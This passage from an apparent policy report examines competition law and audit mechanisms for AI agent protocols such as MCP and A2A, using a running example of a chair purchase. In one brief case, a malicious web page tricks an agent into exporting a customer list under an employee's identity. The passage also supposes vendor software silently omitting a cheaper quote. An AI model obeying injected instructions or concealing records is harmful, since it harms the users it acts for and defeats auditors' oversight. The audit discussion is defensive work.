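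Much of the evidence about the protocols' text is already public. GitHub keeps the history of proposals and changes, and Surtani's foundation tracks 116 open-source agent projects through the Linux Foundation's analytics service. A researcher could compare how often proposals from the founder's employees and from outsiders succeed, and how long each group waits. The comparison would have to account for quality, since full-time engineers may well write better proposals.

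On current evidence, the answer differs between protocols. OpenAI and Stripe clearly controlled ACP under its launch rules, but that isn't yet evidence that they used their control against anyone. Google gave up sole control of A2A and AP2, which is evidence against capture by Google. AP2's independence will first be tested when FIDO's members want something that Google, Visa or Mastercard opposes. For directories and certification, the best evidence would be search rankings, rejected applications and lost sales, but the companies that run these services hold most of it.

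## When do private or shared protocols break competition law?

Controlling a protocol is legal, even for a very large company. A company breaks competition law if it has enough market power and abuses that control, and a group of companies can break it by using a shared protocol to stop competing with each other. For example, a marketplace that handles most office furniture orders might reject the architecture firm's purchasing agent because a rival company made it. Or the makers of the largest agents might meet to write a common format and also agree to keep a newcomer's format out.

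In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and Article 101 prohibits agreements that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act roughly corresponds to Article 102, and Section 1 to Article 101. When a dominant company excludes competitors, the usual remedy is to make it share its interfaces. Sharing them often brings competitors together, which gives them an opportunity to make agreements that restrict competition.

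### When a dominant company must let others connect

The rules against exclusion by a single company apply only if it has a great deal of market power. EU courts generally presume dominance when a company holds at least half of a market, while American courts usually expect a larger share. The French figure of 84% for AI agents doesn't show whether any one company has that much power, because it combines the shares of three companies. A court would need one company's share of a properly defined market, and it isn't obvious how to define the market for messages between agents.

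Even a dominant company can normally choose whom it deals with. The EU Court of Justice defined the main exception in 1998, when the publisher Oscar Bronner wanted a larger Austrian rival to deliver Bronner's newspaper to subscribers' homes. The court held that the rival had to agree only if three conditions were met: its delivery network was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute; its refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner; and the refusal had no objective justification. Bronner lost because it could also sell papers by post and in shops.

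The Court took a different approach to digital platforms in February 2025. Google had refused to make Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, work with the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging points. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the judges distinguished a delivery network that a publisher builds for itself from a platform created for outsiders to use. Someone who wants access to a platform created for outsiders doesn't have to prove that the platform is indispensable.

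The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that refusing to connect another company's app to a platform can be abusive even if the connection would only make the app more attractive. Google could still refuse if it had no template for that kind of app and connecting it would endanger its platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, Google had to develop a template within a reasonable time and could ask for a fair contribution to the cost.

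The European Commission (2026) covers access restrictions and refusal to supply in separate chapters of its new guidelines on abuse of dominance, adopted on 3 September. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies*, the strict indispensability test applies to what a company developed solely for its own use, and the Commission assesses other restrictions more broadly. An agent developer therefore has a better case against a marketplace that opened an agent interface to everyone and then shut out one rival than against a vendor that never let outsiders use its agents' private format. This difference gives companies a slight incentive to keep their protocols closed from the start.

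An excluded company has a weaker claim under American law. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket that it had sold with the fourth for years, and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the owner, largely because it had given up profitable business to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko* (2004), a case about sharing a telephone network, the Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. According to FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, *Trinko* ruled out most claims that don't closely resemble *Aspen*. A vendor whose agent was never admitted to a marketplace would struggle to show that resemblance, because the marketplace would not have ended an existing arrangement.

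A company can also exclude rivals by tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. In Crowell & Moring's summary of the EU test, the two products must be separate, the company must dominate the market for the first, it must coerce customers into taking the second, and the practice must be capable of excluding competitors. The traditional American test also requires two products, market power and coercion, plus an effect on a substantial amount of trade in the second product. A tie that meets this test is normally illegal whatever its benefits. But for platform software, the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2001 to weigh the benefits against the harm.

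A furniture dealer might have a tying claim if a dominant marketplace would list the dealer's chairs only if the dealer also used the marketplace's sales agent. A tying claim about a free protocol would be harder to make, because the dealer could usually support a second protocol as well.

### Microsoft's server protocols

The closest precedent for a dispute over message formats is a case about Microsoft and office servers, which store files, manage printers and check employees' passwords. Windows ran on more than 90% of PCs. In September 1998 Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the information Sun's servers needed to work with Windows as smoothly as Microsoft's own did. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the European Commission that December.

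In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by withholding information about its server protocols and, separately, by tying its media player to Windows. It fined the company €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose complete and accurate specifications of the protocols. Microsoft could keep its source code secret, since rivals only needed to know what the messages looked like and how to respond to them.

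In late 2005, Neil Barrett, the computer scientist who checked Microsoft's documentation for the Commission, called the company's first attempts "totally unfit" for their purpose. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a €280.5 million penalty on Microsoft because the specifications were still incomplete.

The EU's Court of First Instance upheld both findings of abuse against Microsoft, and the original fine, in September 2007. The Commission didn't have to show that every competitor would disappear, only that rivals couldn't remain viable without the information and that effective competition was therefore at risk. In earlier intellectual property cases, courts had considered whether a refusal to license kept a particular new product off the market, but here the judges accepted that a refusal could also harm consumers by holding back technical development. The court agreed with Microsoft on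 one point, ruling that the Commission couldn't give its investigative powers to an outside trustee and make Microsoft pay the trustee's costs.

By then the main argument was about price. Microsoft had asked for 2.98% of a rival's product revenue for the secret specifications and 3.87% for a patent licence. A company selling €1 million of server software a year would have paid €29,800 a year for the specifications alone. In October 2007 Microsoft cut the charge for the specifications to a single payment of €10,000 and offered an optional patent licence at 0.4% of revenue. The developers of Samba, a free program that lets other servers work with Windows, got the specifications two months later through a non-profit that paid the fee.

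In February 2008 the Commission imposed another penalty of €899 million for the earlier prices, which the EU's General Court cut to €860 million in 2012. The three penalties came to about €1.64 billion. Microsoft took nine years from Sun's request to offer affordable terms, a long delay for competitors that need a format now.

### Could a stranger build from the documentation?

The United States imposed a similar remedy on different grounds. American courts had found that Microsoft illegally protected its Windows monopoly, mainly against Netscape's browser and the Java programming language. The final judgment of November 2002 required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with its servers, even though withholding them had not been the violation. The aim was to ensure that new competition could still come from servers.

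A committee of three technical experts monitored Microsoft's compliance, with its own staff and access to Microsoft's source code. Its engineers tried to write working programs from the documentation, as a licensee would have to. When the text left something out or described a message wrongly, they recorded the problem and Microsoft had to fix it. By 2006 there were so many problems that Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation. The court extended this part of the judgment twice, moving its expiry from November 2007 to May 2011.

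MCP and A2A have free licences and public specifications, so a repeat of the quarrel over royalties is unlikely, but a secret extension could bring back the other problems. *Agentic AI* (Suarez, Berger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a lawsuit in which Panasonic allegedly built airline entertainment software on open-source code, then broke the code's licence by refusing to publish that software. A2A's Apache 2.0 licence has no such requirement, so a vendor could legally add undocumented fields under the licence that made its own agents work better with each other than with a rival's. The rival would probably need competition law to get the specification, and would have to prove that the vendor was dominant.

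### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known current dispute about shopping agents concerns access, not message formats. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon in a user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook with users' permission but against Facebook's orders.

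The Ninth Circuit appeals court first suspended the order and then, on 4 August, threw it out. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and the court regarded the assistant as a tool. The requests came from the user's browser, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user. The judges added that a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

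The ruling lifted a temporary ban because Amazon was unlikely to win on the two computer-access claims. It didn't give agents a general right to enter websites, and Amazon may still try to block Comet by technical means. The reasoning also doesn't clearly cover the chair purchase. Part of Perplexity's defence was that its servers didn't contact Amazon's directly, but the architecture firm's agent probably runs on a vendor's servers, which do contact the dealer's server directly.

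Competition law has hardly featured. Perplexity says Amazon wants to suppress a product that threatens its advertising income, but FBT Gibbons, writing before the appeal ruling, noted that nobody had successfully brought a monopolisation claim on this basis.

### AI assistants on WhatsApp

Meta's dispute with European authorities is also about access, but it centers on competition law. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose AI assistants from the interface, which left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp.

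Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and on 24 December it suspended the new terms in Italy. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* interprets Meta's ban as a refusal to deal like the one in *Android Auto*, because Meta had developed the interface for other companies to use.

The European Commission used similar reasoning. Meta readmitted the assistants in March 2026 but charged them a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the ban in practice. On 9 June, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Breaking the order could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Commission had used this emergency power only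 once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get a paid product for free. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), it called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The objection has some force, since running the interface costs money and OpenAI can afford a fee. But a small assistant developer may not be able to afford one, and the Commission wanted to protect the market before such companies left it.

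Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. The summary in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The order lasts until the investigation ends, for at most three years.

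Both authorities acted on a preliminary view of the law, and neither order was a final finding of abuse. FBT Gibbons therefore goes too far, for now, in inferring from the Italian order that competition authorities will treat such bans as presumptively exclusionary. The orders covered who could use the interface and at what price, but Meta still decides the message format.

### When competitors write the rules together

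Competitors can usually agree on a technical standard without breaking the law. A standard limits choice, because most of the companies in effect agree not to make the alternatives, but it also lets more products work together and compete. American and European authorities therefore weigh these effects against each other. They don't tolerate participants using the standard-setting process to keep a competitor out, or using their meetings to fix prices or divide up customers.

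*Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982, shows how a few officials can misuse a respected organisation. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a time delay, when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chair of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chair arranged for a letter asking whether the code allowed a delay. The chair drafted the official reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers. Although the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, the Court held the society itself liable because people with apparent authority had acted in its name.

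In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes packed an open vote on whether the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. They recruited 230 people, paid for them to join the association and attend the meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, but the Court still refused them antitrust immunity because they had an economic interest in the outcome and had packed a private body to get the result they wanted.

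Packing a vote would be difficult in A2A or MCP, because joining either project doesn't give a newcomer a vote. Small permanent groups are more vulnerable to the *Hydrolevel* problem. If an MCP maintainer gave an official but misleading answer that a competitor's extension was insecure, and the maintainer's employer used that answer in sales talks, the competitor might sue the organisation behind MCP as well as the employer.

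Certification carries a related risk. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas industry association denied a new burner its seal of approval, and its members then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the maker's claim proceed. Marketplaces that jointly agreed to reject any agent without a particular badge could face a similar claim. FBT Gibbons suggests checking whether a marketplace applies its identity rule equally. If it exempts its own agent but imposes hard conditions on everyone else's, FBT Gibbons says it is discriminating "with a fraud-control label".

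### Hidden patents and false promises

A company can also exploit a standard by owning a patent that nobody can avoid once products depend on the standard. Rambus, which designs memory chips, took part in the standards body JEDEC in the early 1990s while pursuing patents on features that JEDEC was considering. It didn't disclose this to JEDEC, and it demanded royalties after the industry had adopted the standards.

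The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2006 that Rambus had gained a monopoly by deceiving JEDEC, a standards body, about its patent interests. An appeals court overturned this in 2008 because the FTC hadn't proved that JEDEC would have chosen another technology if it had known about them. The court reasoned that if JEDEC would have kept the same design and only negotiated a lower royalty, the deception had raised prices without excluding a competitor. The European Commission closed its own case in 2009 without finding an infringement, after Rambus agreed to cap its royalties for five years.

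In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), Broadcom alleged that Qualcomm had got its technology into a mobile phone standard by promising to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, a promise it never intended to keep. Another American appeals court held that a deliberately false promise like this can be anticompetitive if the standards body relies on it and the patent owner then breaks it. The court let the claim go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true, and the companies later settled.

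A plaintiff in a dispute over an agent protocol would therefore want evidence of what the developers would have chosen instead. Public proposals that discuss rejected alternatives, as many on GitHub do, could provide that evidence. Suarez and colleagues also point out that outsiders may claim patents on a standard even when the standard is open source. Outsiders who made no promise and took no part in the meetings haven't deceived anyone, so neither case would help much in a suit against them.

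### The EU's four conditions for a safe agreement

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if it meets all four of the conditions they set out. The table applies these conditions to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) and its two main protocols.

| Condition | In the AAIF's favour | Doubtful or unknown |
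|---|---|---|
| Participation is open | Anyone can contribute to MCP and A2A. A small firm can join for $10,000. | Eight companies hold A2A's votes, and MCP's leads can appoint its core maintainers. The number of refused candidates is unknown. |
| The procedure is transparent | Developers discuss changes on GitHub, and anyone can watch the Technical Committee. | MCP's official documents don't state the majority needed to accept a proposal. |
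| Nobody has to comply | The licence doesn't oblige anyone to use the protocols, and members also support others. | Private contracts may require business partners to use one of them. |
| Access is on FRAND terms | The Apache 2.0 licence is free for everyone. | Members that contribute nothing don't license their patents under it. Their relevant patents are unknown. |

A2A's compliance with the guidelines is weakest on participation. Under the guidelines, every competitor in the affected markets should be able to take part in choosing the standard, and the organisation should allocate voting rights by objective and non-discriminatory rules. A2A's published rules contain no way for a rival agent developer to earn a vote.

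Under the guidelines, limiting participation to a smaller group may be acceptable if several standards compete, or if the limit is temporary and everyone can contribute at the important stages. A2A's committee could rely on the second exception, because it describes its present arrangement as a startup phase that should end this month. That defence would weaken if the committee kept postponing the change. MCP has no comparable end date for its leads.

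The patent condition is also open to dispute. Apache 2.0's patent licence clearly covers a company that uses the project's own code. It is less clear whether the licence covers a company that writes its own program from the specification, since the wording refers to the project's "Work".

An agreement that fails a condition can still be legal, but the foundation could no longer be nearly certain of that, and an authority would have to examine the agreement's actual effects. MCP and A2A probably create a good deal of new competition, because they let small developers connect to large vendors' products without paying for permission.

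### Would the American damages law protect a foundation?

A company that wins an American antitrust case normally receives three times its losses. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits the award to the actual loss if the standards body notified the Justice Department and the FTC in time. The act also requires courts to weigh a standard's benefits against its harms.

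The AAIF would have trouble qualifying for the act's protection, which covers only bodies whose procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Open discussion on GitHub helps with openness. But a few large vendors decide on both protocols, which is hard to call a balance of interests, and a veto by an MCP lead is hard to reconcile with consensus. The IETF, with its several levels of appeal, looks much closer to meeting the requirements. The act also doesn't protect the companies that take part in a standards body, so Google or Anthropic could still face triple damages even if the foundation didn't.

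An older law on joint research and production ventures is more promising, because it protects the participants too. OpenDaylight, a networking project at the Linux Foundation, filed a notice under it in 2013. A venture has 90 days to file after the written agreement that forms it, so an agreement signed at the AAIF's launch in December 2025 would have needed a notice by about March 2026. The US government publishes these notices in the Federal Register, which would show whether the foundation filed one. Neither law protects competitors who exchange price information that their joint work doesn't require.

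### Prices that pass between competitors' agents

Suppose three dealers would separately quote 198, 204 and 210 euros per chair. The architecture firm buys 40 from the cheapest and pays 7,920 euros. If one company runs all three sales agents, compares their private quotes and recommends 210 euros to each, the firm pays 8,400 euros, even if the dealers have never communicated with each other.

Lawyers call this pattern hub-and-spoke, where the company in the middle is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. Suarez and colleagues explain that separate agreements between the hub and each competitor traditionally aren't enough in American law, which also requires a "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves. They warn that competitors who use the same agent may share information without knowing it, and that proving intent will be difficult. The hub can be liable too. The EU courts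 upheld a fine on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that helped run a cartel among makers of plastic additives, although it sold none of those products.

The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the clearest guide to where the limits may lie. Under the proposed settlement of November 2025, FBT Gibbons reports, RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data when the software makes recommendations, and may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. FBT Gibbons recommends the settlement as a compliance template for companies that use pricing agents. The template is sensible, but it is weak legal authority because RealPage admitted no liability and a settlement doesn't bind other companies.

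A2A messages travel directly between companies and the Linux Foundation never sees them, so the protocol doesn't create a hub by itself. The risk comes from any company that can read many firms' messages, such as a marketplace, a hosting service or a vendor whose agent works for several dealers. A standard price field would make offers easier to compare, both for the firm receiving them and for the company that can read them all. The foundation could reduce the risk by keeping live commercial data out of its tests and working groups, and vendors could keep each dealer's quotes separate.

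A single message can also be enough to implicate a company. In 2009 the operator of E-TURAS, a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies, sent them a notice that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the notice had colluded, unless they had publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence that they hadn't taken part. It also ruled that sending the notice wasn't enough to prove that an agency had read it. If a dealer's AI sales agent reads a similar message and adjusts its prices before any employee sees it, a court will have to decide whether the dealer knew of the message.

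## Can the record show what agents did and on whose authority?

The court deciding whether the Lithuanian travel agencies had colluded had to know which of them had read a notice in a booking system. A dispute involving AI agents could depend on a similar detail, such as whether anyone at the architecture firm approved spending 8,400 euros on chairs. An investigator would have to find the messages, check that nobody had changed or removed any, and connect them to a person with the authority to approve the purchase. A2A's public specification helps with only a small part of this, because it explains how to read a message once someone has provided it.

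### Who has a copy, and whose name is on it

The definition of `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` is public, but the messages about the chairs travelled over an encrypted connection between two companies, and neither A2A nor MCP requires either company to keep them. The AI vendor whose model read the messages may also have a copy, though perhaps not for long. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), from a security blog, OpenAI keeps data sent through its API for 30 days by default, and for zero days if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. If the firm ordered the chairs on 10 December, a vendor with the 30-day rule would delete its copy on 9 January, before the chairs arrived with broken arms on 14 January.

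A complete set of messages can still identify the wrong party. Many agents log in with an employee's access token, so every system they reach records the employee as the one who acted. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that a malicious web page tricks into exporting a customer list. The export appears in the log as a legitimate one run by the employee.

OAuth, the login standard that A2A agents commonly use, has had a remedy since January 2020. Its token exchange method can put two identities in one token:

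```json
{
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"}
}
```

Here `sub` is the person who delegated the job and `act` is the agent doing it. Darinor believes most agent systems have never adopted this.

Inside a single company, the problem is now fairly easy to solve. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell an engineer's actions on Amazon's cloud from those of a coding agent on the same laptop. Popular coding agents already label their sessions, and the company's login service can copy the label into the token, which carries it to Amazon's log. The method relies on the agent labeling itself accurately. It also needs one administrator to control both the login service and the cloud account, and the architecture firm in Lyon and the dealer in Turin share no administrator.

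Each agent added to the chain makes it harder to show on whose authority a request was made. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose token reaches the system that acts on the request. The usual result, which Trent sums up as "Two Hops Is Where the User Dies," is that the user's identity is lost by the second hop.

### Five protocols and six needs

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), Richard Kang of the cloud company DoiT International and Yudho Diponegoro checked whether the protocols themselves fill these gaps. They drew six needs from organisational theory, research on groups of agents, and rules for businesses, then read five specifications as they stood in June 2026. A protocol "supports" a need if its text defines everything the need involves, and gets "partial" if it defines some of it. They gave no credit for what a developer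 could build on top.

| Need | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing participants | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation: structured argument and reply | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Keeping minority views in the result | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
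| Passing decisions to a human | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Audit and replay** | **Partial** | **Absent** | **Absent** | **Absent** | **Partial** |
| Score out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

ACP here is IBM's protocol, which had merged into A2A the year before. ANP routes messages across networks of agents, and ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

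Most of the table concerns groups of agents that make a decision together, such as five agents judging whether a computer system meets a company's rules. Two agents trading chairs don't need to vote, but the row on audit and replay does apply to them. To earn full marks in that row, a protocol would have to produce a log that reveals tampering and lets an outsider reconstruct the decision.

ERC-8004 got partial credit because records on a blockchain are hard to alter, whatever they contain. A2A got no credit. Its optional Traceability extension gives related messages a common number but doesn't protect them from changes. Even timestamps may depend on an extension. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025), written by Google engineers, uses an extension that adds timestamps to messages and results as its introductory example.

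Some of the ratings are debatable. MCP earned its partial mark for audit because its sessions track a connection and its tools return structured results, but the July release, a month after the comparison, removed sessions. A2A's rating on human decisions seems too harsh, since its `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` state lets a request travel up a chain until someone approves it. But Kang and Diponegoro wanted the protocol itself to define when a decision must go to a person, which A2A doesn't do. They also set a very demanding standard for replay, requiring a "deterministic reconstruction" of the decision. A language model may answer differently when asked the same question again, so an investigator can usually replay the sequence of messages but not the model's choice.

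They think that A2A's extensions could fill all six gaps. Nobody had proposed an extension for the purpose by June.

### How Eon got round the missing fields

Eon's experience with its three specialist agents supports the low mark for A2A. Its assistant answers questions about a company's data, and the right answer can depend on who is asking, because two teams may define an "active customer" differently. Since A2A has no standard place for the user's identity, Eon put it in the conversation number, the field that held `ctx-77` in the chair purchase. According to the account the Agentic AI Foundation published in August, the field now contains the name of the application, the user and the session, separated by slashes. The receiving agent splits the field into these parts and reads the data with that user's own token.

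This works because Eon controls both ends. The dealer's agent in Turin wouldn't recognize a name in a conversation number, and would have no basis for trusting the name if it did. A2A 1.0 also advises clients not to send a number they generated themselves unless they know how the server will handle it.

Eon had more trouble sending an answer's provenance. If an agent reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague who wants to check the figure needs to know which data it came from and how the agent calculated it. Eon wrote its own extension to carry this information. The chair purchase has the same gap. If the architecture firm kept the message, it can prove that the dealer's agent wrote "Only 25 in grey," but not that any stock database contained that number.

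One company's report can't show how common these problems are. But Eon published its complaints on the foundation's own blog, so it had little reason to exaggerate them.

### From the manager's request to the order

In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, proposed that the IETF standardise audit records for agents. The September version of their plan, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), is meant to let an auditor connect what the user wanted, who passed the job to whom, what each agent had permission to do, and what happened.

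In the paper's simplest example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The booking involved three agents, one each for the user, a booking agency and an airline. Each company's log may show only a normal booking, so the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or who owes a refund.

Under the proposal, each participant records its own part, and a common number links the records. Suppose the firm's office manager lets the purchasing agent ask for quotes but wants to approve any order. The four types of record could then look like this. The field names follow the proposal's placeholder samples, but the spending limit and prices were added for this example.

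An **interaction record** captures what people and agents say to each other. The manager's software creates the first one:

```json
{
  "event_id": "int-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-481",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-10T09:00:00Z",
  "type": "interaction",
  "actor": {"type": "user", "id": "office-manager"},
  "content": "Find 40 office chairs with adjustable arms by 15 January, for at most 9,000 euros. Ask me before you order."
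}
```

A **delegation record** shows the authority that one party gives another:

```json
{
  "event_id": "del-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-481",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-10T09:00:05Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": {"type": "user", "id": "office-manager"},
  "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "purchasing-agent"},
  "scope": ["chairs.quote"],
  "constraints": {"max_total": "9000 EUR",
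                  "expires_at": "2026-12-20T18:00:00Z"}
}
```

The dealer offers black chairs for 8,400 euros, and the manager approves. An **authorization transition record** captures the change in what the agent may do:

```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-481",
  "parent_id": "del-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-10T09:11:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": {"scope": ["chairs.quote"]},
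  "new_state": {"scope": ["chairs.quote", "chairs.order"]},
  "trigger": {"type": "user_approval"},
  "actor": {"type": "user", "id": "office-manager"}
}
```

Finally, an **action record** describes the order itself:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-481",
  "parent_id": "auth-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-10T09:12:30Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "purchasing-agent"},
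  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "office-manager"},
  "action": {"type": "api_call", "target": "alder-sales-agent",
             "operation": "order", "total": "8400 EUR"},
  "delegation_chain": ["office-manager", "purchasing-agent"],
  "authorization": {"scope": ["chairs.quote", "chairs.order"],
                    "expires_at": "2026-12-20T18:00:00Z"}
}
```

An auditor can follow the `parent_id` fields back from the order to the manager's request. The price was below the limit, and the approval came 90 seconds before the order. If the agent had ordered at 09:10, the same records would show that it had permission only to ask for quotes. A2A's own messages would look the same in both cases.

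The dealer should also record the order as its server received it, so that an auditor can compare the two accounts. For this to work, the dealer has to know which purchase the order belongs to. The purchasing agent therefore passes on an **audit context** with its message, perhaps in HTTP headers like these:

```text
Audit-Trace-ID: trace-481
Audit-Parent-ID: auth-001
Audit-Actor: purchasing-agent
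Audit-On-Behalf-Of: office-manager
Audit-Delegation-Chain: office-manager, purchasing-agent
```

The login token could carry the same information. Web engineers already use Trace Context, a W3C format, to follow one request through many servers, but that format would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permission.

If the dealer's agent asks a haulier's agent to deliver the chairs, it adds itself to the chain and is not allowed to remove or reorder the earlier names. One participant that doesn't use these methods can break the chain. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal in May, asked for guidance on what happens when one step uses a browser cookie or an API key, neither of which normally carries a record of who delegated what.

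### One changed price and one missing quote

If the firm's AI vendor stores these records in an ordinary database, it could later change one without leaving a trace. A hash chain exposes such changes by giving each record a fingerprint, or hash, calculated from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. The sample audit message in Kang and Diponegoro's paper has a field for that previous fingerprint.

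Real systems compute fingerprints with functions that cover every character and produce very long numbers. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. The first record uses 1 as the previous fingerprint.

| Record | Number in it | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if the quote becomes 8,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
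| The manager's limit | 9,000 | 58 | 58 |
| The dealer's quote | 8,400 | 228 | 728 |
| Chairs ordered | 40 | 129 | 674 |

The quote's fingerprint, for example, is 228, the remainder when 31 × 58 + 8,400 = 10,198 is divided by 997. If someone changes the quote to 8,900 and does nothing else, the stored 228 is wrong, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. Deleting the quote is also detectable, because the order's fingerprint would then have to be 841.

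A careful forger would recalculate everything after the change. The new chain is consistent, but it ends in 674. Anyone outside the company who wrote down 129 on 10 December can prove that the records have changed since. Without such a person, a hash chain offers little protection against the company that keeps it. The company could also cut off the last record, leaving a valid chain that ends in 228.

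Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the purchasing agent first asked another dealer, who offered the same chairs for 8,000 euros. The firm's AI vendor gets a commission from Alder Seating, so the vendor's software never records the cheaper offer. The chain still reads 58, 228, 129, and every check succeeds. Numbering the messages would reveal any missing from a recorded conversation, but not a whole conversation that was never recorded.

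An investigator who knew to ask the other dealer could find the missing offer in that dealer's records. This is why Kühlewind and Birkholz want every participant to keep records. They concede that their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding to deceive the auditor.

### Outside witnesses

A **transparency log** is a list of the fingerprints kept by an outside party. The recording company submits a signed record, or only its fingerprint, and the log's operator returns a receipt. The operator can add entries but can't change old ones without detection, and must show everyone the same history. Web browsers already rely on public logs like this to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Operators usually arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so checking one entry among a million takes only about 20 further fingerprints.

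In the chair example, the firm's vendor would register each record within seconds or minutes of creating it. The vendor could still leave out the cheaper offer, but it would have to decide to do so within that time, before it knew whether anyone would complain. An auditor who doesn't trust a single log can require the vendor to use several.

Logs protect false records just as well as true ones. The proposal's other safeguard, **attestation**, is evidence about the system that produced a record. In the weakest form, the agent signs its own records. In a stronger form, protected hardware reports which software was running and how it was configured, and an independent verifier compares the report with known values. A match could show that the vendor was running the recording software that auditors had examined, not a version that skipped certain offers.

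Attestation can't show why the agent chose Alder Seating. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) warn in their draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* that this text may differ from the process that produced the action. The draft would preserve the written reasoning anyway, which at least lets an auditor look for contradictions. An authentic record also can't establish that the person named in it had the power to approve the purchase. That would depend on the firm's own rules on who may spend 8,400 euros. Wee (2026), an adviser on government AI in New South Wales, makes the general point in *Trust by design* that authenticity alone can't show under whose authority a system acted.

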